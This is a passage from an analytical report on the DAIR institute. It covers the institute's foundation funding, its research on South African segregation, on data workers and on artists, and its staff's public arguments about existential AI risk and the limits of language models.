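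Ford approved its 2023 grant two months before the war began, so that grant isn't evidence either way. Its 2025 grant is good evidence. Ford approved it about a year and a half after DAIR spoke out, with no stated purpose, and it is the largest grant the institute is known to have received. Even if some of it replaced older money, more than $800,000 was new. Ford might have decided otherwise, given what it did to INCITE! in 2004 over a similar statement. MacArthur's 2025 grant is weaker evidence if it was the remainder of a 2023 decision, but MacArthur still had to make a new award to a new legal entity and could have stopped funding DAIR at that point. In 2026, a fund that both foundations belong to chose DAIR for its first round.

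The renewals also came after Gebru had publicly criticized the nonprofit world that pays her. Still, neither Gaza nor criticism of Google has much to do with Ford's or MacArthur's own conduct, and both foundations support DAIR partly so that it will criticize technology companies. A study of how foundations invest their endowments, or one that criticized another of their grantees, would be a harder test of DAIR's independence, but DAIR is not known to have published either.

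An article from 2022 shows how far DAIR's staff had gone in questioning funders. Dylan Baker and Alex Hanna, the institute's first full-time employees, wrote it for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, in a series on public interest technology that Ford sponsored. They proposed four questions for anyone about to fund or join a technology project:

- Does the project put more resources into collecting data and strengthen those who already hold technological power? Baker and Hanna wanted funders to check whether money was going to the charitable arms of large technology companies or to groups that others had neglected.
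- Who is on the research team? It should include people whom the affected community trusts or, better, members of that community, because outsiders tend to arrive with a solution already made.
- How are resources shared with the people affected? Funders should find out whether the community gets paid, whether it keeps ownership of the results, and what it can do if things go wrong.
- Does AI need to be part of the solution, or would something simpler work better?

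Despite Ford's sponsorship, Baker and Hanna asked demanding questions about whether philanthropists were giving money to the wrong people. Judged by the first question, the Partnership on AI would have been a doubtful choice for Humanity AI. But all four questions are about where the money goes. They don't cover where a foundation's money came from, what it is invested in, or what happens to a grantee that displeases the foundation. Gebru raised the treatment of such grantees in her letter the following year.

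Ford now poses the greatest practical risk to DAIR, because its 2025 grant ran only until September 2026. Without another Ford grant, DAIR would have to rely on about $436,000 a year from MacArthur, which ends sometime between late 2026 and late 2027, plus the Humanity AI money and whatever Kapor and individual donors give. DAIR apparently expected more money than that, since it advertised for a communications lead to start on 1 June 2026, four months before the end of Ford's grant.

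## What has the institute found out about the harms of AI?

DAIR's best evidence about the harms of AI concerns the workers who prepare data for it. Its researchers have described how companies pay and discipline these workers, and how clients' assumptions end up in the data. The institute has also mapped segregation in South Africa and set out artists' complaints about image generators. Its staff are better known for arguing that fear of human extinction distracts from present harms, and that language models only imitate text. The evidence for these broader claims is weaker, and the second has become less credible over time.

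### Mapping segregation from space

The Group Areas Act of 1950 forced Black, Coloured and Indian South Africans out of the cities and into townships on the outskirts. South Africa repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but the division is still obvious in aerial photographs. It is harder to see in official land-use data, because the national statistics agency puts townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, "formal residential areas". *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) separated the two so that researchers could measure how segregation changes.

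The team recruited ten graduate students who had grown up in South Africa, at least one from each of the nine provinces. Each student went through all 1,655 places in the category and marked the townships, often after asking relatives or other people who lived there. The team counted a place as a township if three students marked it, or if one did and Wikipedia or another outside source also identified it as a township. They then drew a circle, about the size of a suburban house and its yard, around each building in a record of 12.5 million. By combining the two sources, they could label every pixel of a satellite image as a wealthy neighborhood, a non-wealthy one, a nonresidential one or land without buildings.

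A neural network trained on the land-use areas alone classified 61% of pixels correctly, but mainly because so much of the land was farmland, so the team also used Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The network's kappa was 0.015, barely better than guessing. When the team added the building record and reduced the categories to four, accuracy rose to 96% and kappa to 0.76. The finished dataset has 6,768 images from 2006 to 2017, but only the 550 from 2011 are labeled.

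The team compared the 2011 labels for Gauteng, one of the most populous provinces, with the network's predictions for 2017. About 60% of the newly developed land had become wealthy housing and about 30% non-wealthy housing, which fits other research on the province. But the network classified only about 45% of the pixels labeled wealthy in 2011 as wealthy in 2017. More than half of the province's wealthy land is very unlikely to have changed character in six years, so much of this apparent change is probably error. The team had no 2017 labels to check against and called the results preliminary. Baker and Hanna wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that planners could use the data to learn what had and hadn't reversed the effects of apartheid, though the team did not study this in the paper.

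The project used AI to examine the harm done by a government and barely addressed harm done by AI. The researchers warned, however, that insurers, lenders or armed forces could misuse such maps, so DAIR releases the data only on request and for noncommercial purposes.

### The people who label the data

Data workers are paid to label, sort or moderate the data that AI systems and online platforms depend on. Earlier research had largely blamed biased labels on the workers' own prejudices. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) looked at who had chosen the labels. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. Clients chose the categories and managers passed them down, and by then most people involved took them for granted.

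In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) followed this process in more detail at three online platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They analyzed 210 sets of task instructions and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers. One task asked workers to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and "Ambiguous". This American scheme made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Another task involved hate speech, and a worker called Gonzalo said that the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as an example.

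A worker who disagreed with a category could not safely say so. The platforms' software checked accuracy by showing workers the same item twice and by comparing their answers with those already on file and with other workers' answers. Workers who disagreed with the client or the majority therefore looked inaccurate and risked a ban. Workers wrote guides to help one another match the majority. The resulting dataset was consistent, but it left out disagreements that might have shown the client that a category was bad.

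Workers put up with this because they needed the money. The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was reportedly about $1 a month. The platforms paid out only when a worker's balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost the money. The Argentine company paid the legal minimum, equivalent to $1.70 an hour in 2019. Its workers told the researchers they were satisfied, and many were proud to have a desk job. But the company deliberately hired from slums, and a project manager said it preferred to turn down applicants who might find work elsewhere.

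The same dependence casts doubt on how freely workers consented to some tasks. The Argentine company had employees photograph their own and their relatives' identity cards, then make altered copies, to train a system to detect forged documents. They signed consent forms, but a confidentiality agreement kept managers from fully explaining why the client wanted the pictures. In Venezuela, workers signed contracts in English, which most of them read poorly.

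These studies explain how such things happen, but not how often. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through online worker groups and personal referrals, so their sample leaves out people without such contacts. They also did not trace any label to a finished product to see whether it hurt someone. The pay figures are at least five years old. The account of how categories get into the data is more reliable, because the instructions support what the workers said.

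### Workers as researchers

Miceli's next project put data workers in charge of the research. The Data Workers' Inquiry launched in July 2024 with 15 of them. By 2025 it had involved 25 people from ten countries, who produced 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films, according to *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025). The project was modelled on a 100-question survey that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Each participant chose a research question about their own workplace, interviewed coworkers and decided how to present the results. The project paid each participant €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours, or about €1,750 to €2,450. It also provided training, a budget for paying interviewees and artists, legal review before publication, and a trauma therapist for those who needed one.

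Botlhokwa Ranta had moderated content for Meta through Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. She interviewed migrant women who had worked there and wrote an illustrated booklet about gender-based violence and the control that work visas gave the employer over the women. Three moderators in Germany, employed by the outsourcing company Telus Digital, recorded a podcast about their work for Meta. They named both companies despite their confidentiality agreements, but used pseudonyms and distorted their voices. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film about working for several platforms while chronically ill. Fasica Gebrekidan reported on African moderators who had developed mental illness and drug dependency.

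An outside researcher would have struggled to get this material. For her earlier fieldwork, Miceli needed the Argentine company's permission and signed a confidentiality agreement to get it. The Inquiry's participants already worked for the companies they described. They were paid and credited as authors, and their work was published for free, as DAIR's research principles call for.

The Inquiry is less useful for judging how widespread these conditions are. It accepted only workers who were already involved in organizing their colleagues, and who are more likely than most to have grievances. The participants also asked different questions in different formats, so nobody can add up their answers. The Inquiry's organizers wrote that they sometimes had to restructure participants' work to make it clear, at the risk of changing what the person meant. One participant supported free-market policies,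 which made the organizers wonder whether they had assumed that workers would share the project's Marxist politics.

DAIR's research has continued to draw on these workers. *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a 2025 conference paper, has 13 authors, including Gebrekidan, Gebru, Hanna and Miceli. Another is M. Estefanos, presumably the refugee advocate whom Gebru hired in DAIR's first year.

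### Artists and image generators

*AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), by Harry Jiang, Lauren Brown and colleagues, took a similar approach to artists, another group whose work goes into AI. Hanna, Gebru and several working artists were among the authors. Companies had trained image generators on pictures from the internet without asking the people who made them, and users could request images in a particular artist's style. The paper describes how this harms artists through lost income, damage to their reputations, and plagiarism or copyright infringement. It recommends laws that would force companies to disclose their training data, and tools that would help artists keep their work out of it.

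The paper's evidence consists mostly of reported cases, lawsuits and earlier scholarship. This is enough to show that particular artists lost control of their work, but not to estimate how much income the profession has lost. The complaint about consent is better supported, because it concerns how companies obtained the pictures and doesn't depend on what artists earned afterward. An artists' collective, Arte Es Ética, translated the paper into Spanish, and Gebru valued the translation more than academic recognition.

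### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

DAIR's staff have reached more people through public argument than through these studies. Hanna and Emily Bender host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which had 32,000 downloads by December 2023. They also wrote a book, *The AI Con* (2025), which argues that companies exaggerate what AI can do to gain money and power. In its December 2023 letter, DAIR called for attention to "real harms of AI, rather than imagined 'existential risks'", meaning the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

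In 2022, Baker and Hanna asked "safety for whom?" They argued that companies concerned with AI safety took the technology's arrival for granted and worried about a future catastrophe, while the energy used to train models was adding to a climate crisis that had already driven people in poorer countries from their homes. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres traced these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They also objected that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and recommended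 building systems with a defined purpose.

Critics object that the acronym groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want to stop it. An idea can also be correct despite its ugly origins. The objection about testing is stronger, and many researchers who worry about extinction would agree with it.

Present and future risks can also both be real. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that AI could worsen social injustice and that people could lose control of it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines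 about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

This counts against the claim as it applies to the public. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they could still be distracted, but DAIR has not published a measurement of this. Whether the word "imagined" is accurate depends on how capable AI systems can become, and DAIR's staff took a firm view on that early on.

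### What can language models do?

In 2022 Baker and Hanna rejected a journalist's suggestion that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, was mastering language. They agreed with Bender that such models were "oriented toward replicating patterns of existing text". They doubted that anyone could build reliably on models with so many faults. They preferred small systems made for one task, such as finding a bone abnormality in an X-ray.

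Mathematics is a good test of this view, because nobody can copy the solution to an unsolved problem from existing text. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025. djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need less insight than a proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

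Baker and Hanna's description of these systems as replicating patterns was a poor guide to what language models would become. They used it to argue that the systems were limited. The description can still hold if patterns include ways of reasoning that produce new proofs, but then it no longer implies any particular limit. The results in mathematics don't settle whether the models understand anything the way a person does. They also don't refute Baker and Hanna's other claim, that AI is the right solution to only a narrow set of social problems, since many social problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence.

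DAIR wrote in a 2023 letter that organizations like the translation company Lesan outperformed large companies' general-purpose models, but it gave no figures. DAIR also argues for small models on the grounds that a language's speakers should profit from technology built on their words, and this argument doesn't depend on which model translates better.

The findings on labor, consent and bias also hold whatever the models can do. A Venezuelan worker lost a week's pay to an unexplained ban, however good the resulting system was. Artists have the same complaint about consent however well an image generator works, and a better one probably leaves them with less work. A more capable model may also learn a client's racial categories more faithfully. DAIR's staff often presented exploitation and exaggerated claims about AI as linked, but the evidence of exploitation did not depend on whether those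 claims were exaggerated.

### Influence on practice and law

DAIR claimed in its 2023 letter that its work had changed how people develop AI and had "helped enact policy that protects marginalized groups". As evidence of changed practice, it noted that major conferences now required researchers to document their datasets, for instance with datasheets, which record how a dataset was made, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first posted in 2018, when she worked in industry, so the requirement is good evidence of her influence but not of DAIR's.

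On policy, the letter cited transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and in an American executive order. It did not say which provisions came from DAIR's work, and many other groups had asked for transparency. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The Data Workers' Inquiry has reached lawmakers more directly. Fuentes Anaya testified at the European Parliament, and Miceli read out a letter there with the German moderators' demands. The organizers say the findings have informed policymakers but don't name a law that changed as a result. The clearest effect was in Nairobi, where Ranta learned that migrant moderators had lost their jobs and could not afford to go home. She and the organizers worked with other groups to set up a fund that paid for new passports and tickets for 11 women.

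### Which work can the grants take credit for?

Baker and Hanna used the South African dataset and the study in Argentina and Bulgaria to illustrate DAIR's approach. Both are fair examples, but the founding grants paid for little or none of the work.

| Work | When the research took place | Other support | Share due to the founding grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Bulgaria study (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang) | Before DAIR existed | Technical University of Berlin and Weizenbaum Institute | None |
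| South African dataset (Sefala and colleagues) | About two years, ending in 2021 | South African scholarship, Google, Nvidia and the Deep Learning Indaba, a summer school | The last few months at most |
| Argentina and Venezuela study (Miceli and Posada) | Fieldwork from 2019 to 2021 | German research ministry, a Canadian development agency and the Schwartz Reisman Institute | Possibly some of Miceli's time |
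| Data Workers' Inquiry | 2023 to 2025 | German research ministry | Substantial but shared |

The South African project had produced a University of the Witwatersrand thesis, *Using satellite images and computer vision* (2020), before Gebru left Google. Sefala's CV (*Raesetje Sefala CV 2021*) dates her DAIR fellowship from August 2021, two months before Ford approved its grant. The paper thanks DAIR for funding, but it also thanks Google, which had given Sefala a research award and computing credits. At least in this case, Google supported the kind of research that Gebru wanted to make independent of corporate money.

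Miceli and Posada named DAIR as one of Miceli's employers but not as a funder. The grants are more likely to have supported the art paper and *The AI Con*. Gebru and Hanna were working for DAIR when the paper appeared, and Hanna was when the book came out, so general support probably paid for some of their time.

The Data Workers' Inquiry is the work that can best be credited to the grants, since it names DAIR as one of its two funders. If all 25 participants worked the planned hours, their pay came to between €44,000 and €61,000 in total, far less than Ford's or MacArthur's first grant. Staff, therapists, lawyers and production cost extra. DAIR shares the credit, because the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry* presents the project as Weizenbaum's too, and Miceli told the Data Workers' Inquiry that she had drawn on relationships from her earlier research. DAIR's money helped turn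 those relationships into paid work for the data workers.
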